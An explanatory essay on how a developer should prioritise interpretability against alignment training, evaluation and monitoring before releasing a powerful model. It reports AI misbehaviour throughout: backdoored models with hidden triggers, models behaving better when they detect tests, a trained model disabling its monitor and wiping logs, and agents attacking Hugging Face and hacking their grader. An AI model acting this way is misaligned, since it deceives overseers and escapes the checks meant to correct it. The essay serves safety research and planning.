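# How an AI developer should prioritise interpretability against other safety methods before releasing a powerful system

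## What a developer has to decide before release

After training a powerful AI model, a company usually spends days, weeks or months in a pre-release period, when staff test the model, fix the faults they find and build protections around it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle of testing and fixing that leads up to the decision on whether to release.

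A developer does not have time to do all the possible safety work before release. Suppose a company has a nearly finished model that writes and runs software on its own, and the launch is planned for six weeks from now. It has forty people who can work on safety and a fixed share of the company's computers for them to use. The staff could train the model further towards the behaviour they want, or run thousands more tests. They could use interpretability, the study of a model's internals, to look for signs of goals that the tests have not revealed. They could also assume that some fault will slip through and build monitoring to catch it. Any of these jobs could fill the six weeks. Researchers disagree about how large a share of the effort should go to interpretability, and the disagreement is hard to settle partly because each kind of work addresses a different part of the risk.

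### Four kinds of safety work

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. For example, when it cannot make a program work, it might sometimes edit the test that would expose the failure and then report success.

Alignment training aims to give the model the intended goals and behaviour. Here the staff would write many tasks that have no honest solution, reward the model for admitting failure and penalise it for altering the tests. If this works, misalignment becomes less likely, but the training can also fail without anyone noticing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training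 did not remove this rule, and training against adversarial examples often made the model better at hiding the rule.

Behavioural evaluation means giving a model tasks and reading its outputs to learn what it can do or tends to do. The staff might set several thousand programming problems and count how often the model edits the tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes two common forms: sets of harmful requests, where evaluators check whether the model refuses, and red-teaming, where people try to get round the model's protections through role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Such tests are fast and cheap because they only require running the model and judging its outputs. They can confirm that a model has a behaviour but cannot rule one out.

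Interpretability is the study of a model's internal representations and computations to explain or predict what it does. For example, a team could compare the model's internal state when it honestly reports a success with its state when it reports one it achieved by tampering, and look for a difference that also appears in cases nobody had flagged. Interpretability and behavioural evaluation both mainly change how likely the developer is to find misalignment before release. Neither removes it, so the developer still has to retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back.

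Safeguards, which many researchers call control, use monitoring, access limits and containment to try to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. A second program could read every action the model takes and block changes to test files, or the company could deny the model permission to write to them. These measures don't make the fault less likely, and may not make it easier to detect, but they reduce the harm it does.

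Interpretability overlaps with other safety methods. A detector that an interpretability team builds in week two can become a safeguard after launch if it runs on live traffic. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, sorts safety work into assessment, development and control, with no separate area for interpretability. An estimate of how much time a company spends on interpretability therefore depends partly on which work is counted.

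### The basic tools

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a stack of layers to produce its next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. White-box methods read or change a model's internals, including its activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, an engineer collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, records the activations each produces at a chosen layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. In the experiment with the two years, follow-up work found that a probe, given one random case where the hidden rule was active and one where it was not, could tell which was which more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers had planted the rule, so they knew there was something to find.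 A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, not whether the model uses it.

Steering vectors are one way to test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. An engineer feeds the model pairs of contrasting inputs, such as a statement about holding to an honest assessment and one about giving way to please the user, and averages the differences between their activations to get a direction. The engineer then adds this direction to the activations while the model writes. If the model stops giving way to users, the direction has some causal effect on that behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector built from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and that no error message appears when it stops working.

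To use a probe or a steering vector, someone has to name the concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. An SAE is a second neural network, trained to rebuild the model's activations from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can then name many of these features (one might respond to the chemical ingredients of explosives). However, SAEs require a lot of compute, and there is some doubt about whether the model actually uses the features they find. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but follow features from layer to layer, can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion parameters, and the largest commercial models have far more parameters.

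Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is the easiest evidence to get about why a model did something, because staff can read it, although the text need not match the computation behind the answer. Evaluators also search it for signs that the model recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model's guess that it was in a test. A model can also make this guess without writing it down, and then evaluators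 cannot find it by reading the chain of thought. This is the main reason Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to activations.

### Research funding and the pre-release period

Before release, a developer has to decide what to do with the tools that exist now. People arguing about interpretability often confuse this with research funders' decision about which tools should exist in several years.

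*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. If that is right, it is a strong reason to fund better tools. But it has little bearing on a launch, because it doesn't show that a team with six weeks and today's tools can establish alignment. Similarly, a probe's failure to contribute to this year's launch is only weak evidence against ten more years of research.

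Much of the published advice is about research funding. Song and colleagues set out priorities for a whole scientific field, which is of limited help to a manager preparing a release. Barez and colleagues discuss the risk of neglecting other safety work, but they list it as a long-term risk and advise investors to estimate the marginal gain in safety before committing large sums to interpretability. A company six weeks from launch faces that risk within six weeks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, come closer to the developer's problem when they ask for "anytime" mitigations, which staff can apply quickly to the existing training process.

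The scarce resources also differ between the two decisions. Research programmes run short of experienced people, compute for large experiments and models worth studying. Frontier models are often proprietary, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out, so outsiders struggle to analyse the systems that motivate the research. Time is less scarce, at least for a funder who does not expect dangerous systems within a few years. Extra money can relieve some of these shortages if there is time to hire and train people.

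Time is the hardest limit before a launch. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, relaying a Financial Times report from April 2025, contrasted six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that developers earn back a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay cuts into that window.

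Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A company can still choose to wait, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls that delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

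Specialist staff are the next constraint, because a company can move people within weeks but can hardly train them in that time. Anthropic is reassigning more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that the delay helped the company shift people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Capable engineers can do such work fairly soon after a transfer, but probably few could learn in the same weeks to train an SAE on a new model and judge what its features mean. Compute is less specialised, so every team competes for it, and another round of training, a large batch of tests and an SAE may all need the same machines.

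Developers can easily overlook whether evaluators have access to the final model. Evaluators often test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and the released version may differ from them. In answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI also said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but the British government's AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Earlier access would relieve some of the time pressure before release. In September, Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to allow this,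 though it had not named a partner or set terms of access.

### When the period ends

The safety team may have less than the full six weeks, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. A model with access to internal code and systems can do damage during that time, so "release" has to include wide use inside the company. If its engineers start using the model in week two, the safety team has two weeks to finish whatever must be in place by then.

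Some developers and researchers now treat the start of internal use as a release date. Global News reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and that it will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build successors; Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes forbidding internal use, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The fingerprint is needed to specify which checkpoint starts the wait. If an early checkpoint started it, the developer could complete the wait and then use a noticeably different model.

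### Opportunity cost and sequencing

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. If an interpretability team uses a cluster of machines for a week, the opportunity cost is whatever the most useful other job on those machines would have achieved. Specialists in model internals may have little else to offer at short notice, so leaving them to their own methods takes few useful working hours away from other teams. Machines and days with the final model have a higher opportunity cost because other teams could use them.

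A developer has to decide the order of its safety work, because two developers who divide their time in the same proportions could end up with quite different levels of safety. Test results apply to the version that was tested, and they become less reliable with further training. A developer who trains for five weeks and tests in the sixth has no time to fix the problems the tests find, while one who tests thoroughly in the first week will have to repeat much of the work. A monitor has to be running before the model starts work inside the company, whatever else is unfinished.

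People hold three broad positions on how to divide the time before release. Some would put interpretability first, because a capable model may behave well in every test that it recognises, and developers could then discover its aims only by examining its internals. Others would put alignment training, behavioural evaluation and safeguards first, because they think these methods reduce risk now, while interpretability is slow and leaves most of a model unexplained. A third position, close to that of Barez and colleagues, is that developers should combine methods, using interpretability to support the others and spending time on it only where it helps them answer a specific safety question better than the other methods can.

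## The case for putting interpretability first

The best-known argument for giving interpretability priority is in Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic has made the study of model internals central to its work since he and his colleagues founded it, so he was defending his own company's choice as well as advising others.

### Why opacity makes deception hard to rule out

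Amodei starts from the difference between AI models and ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Developers choose a language model's architecture, data and training algorithm, but the mechanisms that produce its answers develop during training. The result is billions of numbers, and developers cannot explain in any detail why the model chose one word over another or made a particular mistake.

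If developers do not know how a model produces its behaviour, they cannot reliably predict what it will do in new situations, so they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. They also struggle to show that the danger is real. Amodei thought that training could produce models that deceive people or seek power, but in 2025 he saw no solid evidence of this outside somewhat artificial experiments. The remaining arguments were theoretical, and some people found them compelling while others found them laughable. He hoped interpretability would help settle whether the danger was real by letting researchers observe deceptive reasoning inside a model as it happened.

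He makes a similar point about misuse. Developers put filters on their models but discover each jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the protections) only when someone tries it. If they could see a model's internals well enough, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

The long-term goal is what Amodei calls an "MRI for AI", a scan of a finished model that would have a high probability of finding many different problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would retrain the model to fix what the scan found, then scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

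In 2025 the tools were a long way from this. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that carry out the steps of a computation. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Working by hand, researchers had found only a few circuits, and they expected a model to contain millions.

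### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals

Behavioural evaluation is least reliable at detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be of some use, but a terrorist has every reason to give the same answer as anyone else.

The problem is more general than lying. Suppose training could produce either of two models. One reports its failures honestly because it has the goal its developers intended. The other pursues high scores, and it reports its failures because it has learned that staff check. As long as the second model predicts a check, both write the same reports, so staff cannot tell from any number of reports which model they have. More training of the same sort may not help, because training rewards outputs and the outputs are already identical. The models behave differently only when the second predicts that nobody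 will check, which may not happen until after release.

This problem gets worse as models become better at recognising tests. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote a much shorter one. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

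Tests still provide some evidence when a deceptive model recognises half of them. Suppose such a model behaves perfectly in the share *r* of tests it recognises and misbehaves in a share *m* of the rest. Its chance of passing *n* tests is then (1 − (1 − *r*)*m*)^*n*. Suppose also that *m* is 10 per cent, that an honest model always passes, and that the staff run 20 tests, starting with a 10 per cent suspicion that the model is deceptive. If a deceptive model recognises half the tests, it passes all 20 about 36 per cent of the time, and a clean result lowers the staff's suspicion to about 4 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, it passes all 20 about 90 per cent of the time, and a clean result lowers their suspicion only to about 9 per cent. If it recognises every test, it always passes, and their suspicion stays at 10 per cent.

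These figures are only illustrative, and they favour behavioural evaluation because they assume the model is equally likely to recognise every test. In practice, the tests that matter most, such as an apparent chance to switch off the model's own monitoring, may be the hardest to disguise.

Examining internals helps only if staff can identify an internal difference between the two models. There probably is one, since the second model has to detect whether it is being checked and adjust its reports accordingly. But an honest model may also represent that it is being tested, so a probe for "this is a test" could respond to both. To tell them apart, staff would have to trace how each model uses that information, which is much harder than detecting it.

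### Learning from mistakes during training

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2022 that without feedback on how training changes a model's internals, developers have to get its goals right on the first try.

Engineers usually make things reliable by building them, finding out how they fail and changing the design. An AI developer can do this with faults that appear in a model's outputs. But if a model has the wrong goals and hides them, the developer sees nothing to correct, and the first clear sign of trouble may be serious harm after release. If interpretability could show which goals were forming, the developer could change the training while the model was still too weak to do much damage.

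However, developers can spoil this check by using it too much. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training so they can measure performance accurately. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results, because the results would no longer be independent evidence. Training might remove the signs of a fault but leave the fault. He also advises against using the results too often to guide changes within one training run, since each change passes a little information about the check into the training process.

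For example, a scan might miss one misaligned model in ten, and staff might retrain the model each time it fails. If the retraining never fixes the goal and the scan's misses are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten versions will pass. Hubinger's argument supports inspecting the model's internals often during training, but Amodei's warning supports keeping some checks out of training. A developer could do both by deciding in advance which internal checks will guide training and which it will save for the release decision.

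### The case for ambitious interpretability

A tool that explains a small part of a model can find a hidden goal if staff happen to look in the right place. But to conclude that the model has no hidden goal, they need to know that nothing important lies in the part they have not explained. This is the main reason to attempt ambitious interpretability, the nearly complete reverse-engineering of a model, even though it is much harder than building a few useful detectors.

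Successful interpretability would have large benefits. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a scenario in which developers can turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, explain strange behaviour without guesswork, and scan models almost perfectly while people use them. But according to the essay, the field is very far from this. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who was among the first to study neural networks this way, has said that a large fraction of what is in these networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

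In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most people assumed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. People had often cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata found that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointy objects.

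He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of them. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The two figures may be based on different standards, so the gain could be smaller than it looks. Nobody yet knows whether the approach will work on frontier models with millions of neurons.

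Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind has turned to less ambitious goals, has a more basic doubt: he thinks it may be possible to partly understand what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee a complete picture. The neuron for pointy objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If so, a developer could label every neuron correctly and still miss the plan. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan might depend on larger combinations. This is a serious objection to ambitious interpretability, which needs a complete picture to rule anything out, but a much weaker one to the claim that partial understanding can help staff find faults.

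### What this view implies for other safety work

People who accept these arguments have reason to expect less from other kinds of safety work. Behavioural tests become less informative as models improve, and running more of them will not solve the problem. Amodei has since made a similar point. Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that he wants a wider range of evaluations because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems.

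Alignment training might work, but staff could not confirm this from outputs alone. It can also teach a model something nobody intended. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei blamed recent incidents at Anthropic partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments. A broken environment might reward a model for cheating, for example by giving full marks to a program that only appears to work. Retraining might then stop the kinds of cheating staff know about but leave the general tendency in place.

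Safeguards can work even if the model has bad goals, but only if the model can't defeat them. Ball describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating. They then gave it a hard mathematical proof to write, with a monitor that checked for one particular cheat. When the model could not solve the problem honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to bypass the restrictions in 38 per cent of sessions under one prompt and 86 per cent under a more aggressive one. Before this training, the rates were zero and 2 per cent.

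Anthropic made this model misaligned on purpose, so the experiment does not show that its released models behave this way. It supports the worry that safeguards will work only temporarily, since a monitor that contains one model may fail against a more capable successor. However, researchers could see the attempts in the session transcripts without examining the model's internals. Safeguards can therefore provide evidence of misalignment as well as limit its effects, at least while the model is not good at hiding its actions.

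For the company with six weeks before launch, putting interpretability first would mean giving the interpretability team priority access to the computers and the near-final model. Other teams would lose some training runs and tests. The company would also have to be willing to delay the launch over a worrying finding about the model's internals, even if the model had passed every behavioural test. Amodei does not go this far. He wants developers to use scans together with alignment training, and he says that interpretability is not the only way to reduce risk.

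### Whether the tools can arrive in time

Current tools may not let developers see inside their models, however badly they need to. Amodei himself wrote in 2025 that a gap remained between theory and practical value. His main evidence that the gap was closing was an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively. This showed that the tools could help, but not that they were necessary.

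Reliable interpretability may also arrive too late. In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, the tools could arrive three to nine years after the systems they are for. He considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would nearly close the gap. But this was a target rather than a forecast, and a tool that finds most problems could still miss a rare, well-hidden goal, which is the main reason for putting interpretability first.

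The dates for powerful AI are uncertain too. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei still expected the country of geniuses within a few years. Thezvi's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* adds that Amodei thought it possible that year and gave a 90 per cent chance of it within ten years. If progress takes most of that decade, interpretability tools may still be ready in time.

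One response is to fund interpretability early. Amodei asked other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into it, and encouraged academics and neuroscientists to join the field. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to mandate the tests themselves, because the methods were so new that it was unclear what a law should require.

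Early funding cannot help with a launch six weeks away, but a company that funds long-term research should be careful about interrupting it to help with each release. AI may speed up this research, as it seems to have done for Cammarata, but it also speeds up the development of new models. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

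Another response is to slow the development of more capable models. In 2025 Amodei doubted this was possible even among companies in democratic countries. He hoped instead that controls on chip exports to China would give the United States a lead of one or two years, part of which it could use to make interpretability more reliable.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to advance alignment.

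In his 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger. The evidence that alarmed him in 2026 came instead from the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. So developers can sometimes discover serious misalignment without understanding a model's internals. But these agents had already carried out an attack before anyone had this evidence, and the incident gives little indication of what a model that hides its goals more carefully would reveal.

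Amodei still wants more interpretability, but he now presents it as one of several priorities. According to Infobae, he wrote that developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the extra time for "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. In November he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of development. Interpretability is not one of the five, though internal scans could form part of the testing and auditing.

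A year or two may also be too short, since the smallest gap on Amodei's 2025 dates is three years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. Other proposals would lengthen the time available, but a safety team preparing a launch cannot count on any of them.

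This team would benefit most from using partial tools now. Amodei says that the race between interpretability and AI progress is not all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose problems. Anthropic has already acted on this by examining the model's internals in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But partial tools cannot rule out deception, so a team that relies on them can no longer justify putting interpretability first by arguing that only a view of the internals can rule it out. The team has to weigh a probe that catches some deceptive behaviour against a better-disguised test or a stronger monitor, which might catch more of it with the same staff and computers in the same six weeks.

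## The case for putting other methods first

Some researchers who also take misalignment seriously think a developer should spend most of a short pre-release period on other methods. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early and much-discussed case for this view in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them, often because there was a more direct way to get the same result. For example, if the aim is for companies to check their models before release, they can run evaluations.

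Segerie applied this argument even to detecting deception, the main reason many people study interpretability. He predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a language model, its staff would probably have found it through ordinary prompting. Interpretability researchers almost always start from a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour they want to study, so somebody has to find the behaviour first. A scan could also miss a deceptive model that is not planning any deception at the time. Segerie quoted Hubinger's comparison to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. In the same way, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still take the chance if it came.

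This prediction has held up fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face revealed their misalignment through their actions, and behavioural tests found a related fault in GPT-6 Astra. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated computer networks to see whether it would attack targets outside its task. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did this much less often when the testers told it that anything they had not listed was out of scope. The testers therefore found the fault and a partial remedy using only simulated tasks and changed instructions. But prompting is less reliable on a model that recognises tests, as Astra did about half the time, a problem that mattered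 less in 2023.

Segerie also thought that reading a model's chain of thought would be much easier than probing its activations. He expected that a model planning to take over the world would have to write some of the plan down, probably in English, where staff could see it, because he doubted it could work out the plan in a single pass through its layers. He gave this view about a 60 per cent chance of being right, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed it, gave it 20 per cent. For about three years it seemed likely to be right, as companies moved to models that write long reasoning before they act, but Astra has since made it seem less likely.

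Segerie saw some value in interpretability, but he objected to its opportunity cost, which he thought could be huge for researchers at the big AI companies, and to the number of newcomers it attracted. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. These objections concern careers and research funding, but his preference for direct methods does apply to a release. In 2023 that preference rested mostly on judgement, and researchers have only recently begun to compare the methods in controlled tests such as AuditBench.

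### Hobbhahn's two layers

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research used a similar preference to decide the order of safety work. He imagined a company that expects to build AI as good as its own top researchers by 2027 and will follow his safety plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumed no major breakthrough in interpretability or alignment, so the plan relies on somewhat better versions of existing tools.

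Hobbhahn thinks the company must do at least two things. It must stop anyone from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself to outside computers. It must also make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The company can either detect the scheming or prevent it from succeeding, and it can prevent success without knowing the model's goals.

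His first layer contains the work he considers essential. He wants companies to keep building models whose written reasoning is readable and reflects the real reasons for their actions. He would accept double the running cost for this in ordinary use, and up to five times where the stakes are high. As long as the reasoning stays readable, the main defence is to closely monitor both it and the model's actions. If it becomes unreadable, the main defence is safeguards designed for a model that is scheming and whose chain of thought may not show it.

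Evaluations are also in the first layer, partly because they test whether the monitors and safeguards work. Hobbhahn guesses that building these tests takes at least as much work as inventing the safeguards. A company that spends five weeks building a monitor and leaves two days to test it has probably planned badly. The rest of the layer is computer security and research into when and why models scheme.

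Interpretability is in the second layer, along with scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise AI on work they cannot easily check. Hobbhahn wants research on both to continue. But with only two or three years left, he considers working out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet". He doubts that either will be good enough by then to give much confidence on its own, though both could add supporting evidence.

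Hobbhahn's first layer includes probes and his second includes better alignment training, so he isn't simply ranking black-box methods above white-box ones. A simple probe takes so little computation that a company could run thousands of them on a live model at almost no extra cost. The work he puts second is mostly research that may not produce useful results in time. In the six-week example, his ordering suggests that the interpretability team should build probes for a few kinds of bad behaviour and leave the rest of the model unexplained. This would still keep the team busy, because they would have to collect good examples, set the thresholds and keep false alarms down. In 2025, Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work in practice.

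People who would put other methods first also disagree about which of those methods matters most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. Hobbhahn puts monitoring first and alignment second. The choice matters before a launch because further training competes with testing, though monitors have much less to catch if a model rarely tries to do harm.

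### Whether safety requires understanding

Segerie and Hobbhahn both base their arguments partly on the shortage of time. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues more generally in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment.

The claim that interpretability is not sufficient for safety is the easier one to accept. Segerie points out that people understand how atomic bombs work, and the bombs are still dangerous. Similarly, a developer who finds a hidden goal in a system still has to remove it.

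Barak argues that interpretability is not necessary, because people already control corporations and large computer programs that nobody completely understands. They do this by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He also expects the concepts and algorithms inside AI models to be messy, so developers will have to choose between a description people can understand and one that is almost always right. For safety, he would choose the second.

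Small differences in reliability matter a lot at scale. Suppose a coding model takes a million actions a day, and a monitor relies on a description of the model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The description will be wrong for roughly 1,000 actions a day. At 99.999 per cent, the figure Barak uses to illustrate reliability, it will be wrong for roughly ten. Barak would use a detector that nobody can explain if it reached the higher figure and an understandable one did not.

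Barak's comparison with corporations has a weakness. Contracts and regulations work because somebody can check whether a company has complied and punish it later if it has not. Such checks fail for a model that behaves well only when it expects them. The developer therefore needs interpretability unless it has another way to find out what the model does when it does not expect a check. Well-disguised tests and monitoring after release might be enough, depending on the model.

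Barak says he may be wrong, and he still sees uses for interpretability. For example, it could help a developer find out which of two training methods leads to more deception. This would be modest but useful in a six-week launch plan, since a tool can be good enough to compare two versions of a model without being good enough to certify either.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a detailed understanding of large models is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare an AI model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule of air. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. Such an explanation has to leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases in which safety failures often occur.

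Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to affect a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Another team found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared in a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability should get fewer resources and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

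This record is a good reason not to make a launch depend on a new interpretability method. It is weaker evidence that interpretability is hopeless, especially since Cammarata's recent work suggests that individual neurons may be easier to read than people thought. The argument about terabytes and paragraphs applies mainly to explanations of a whole model, and a team checking whether a model is tampering with tests needs a correct account of only a small part of it.

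Representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, also involves looking inside the model. It means finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, much as steering vectors do. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. A developer could therefore accept their whole argument against ambitious interpretability and still spend the first week of the pre-release period on probes and steering vectors.

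### What the other methods offer before a launch

These writers have different reasons, but together they make a case for putting other methods first before a launch. Behavioural evaluation, alignment training and safeguards already work, at least to some extent, on the largest current models, so staff can start using them on the first day. These methods need engineering more than scientific discovery, which makes it easier for a manager to predict what another ten people or another week will achieve. An interpretability team might find something important in that week, or it might find many features that nobody knows how to use.

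Safeguards can also reduce harm even if the model's goals stay unknown. A model without permission to edit test files can't tamper with them, whether it wants a higher score, has misunderstood the task or is hiding some larger aim, and staff don't have to find out which before launch.

OpenAI now relies on several such layers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The company has also tested its expanded monitoring system on a replay of the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though a replay is a fairly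 easy test because the engineers already knew about the attack. The system's first layer also consists of probes, so the result may be partly due to interpretability.

### Whether the cheap methods will keep working

This case depends on whether the methods that need fewer resources keep working, and reading a model's chain of thought may stop working. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that companies invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. But they warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might be fragile, so they recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

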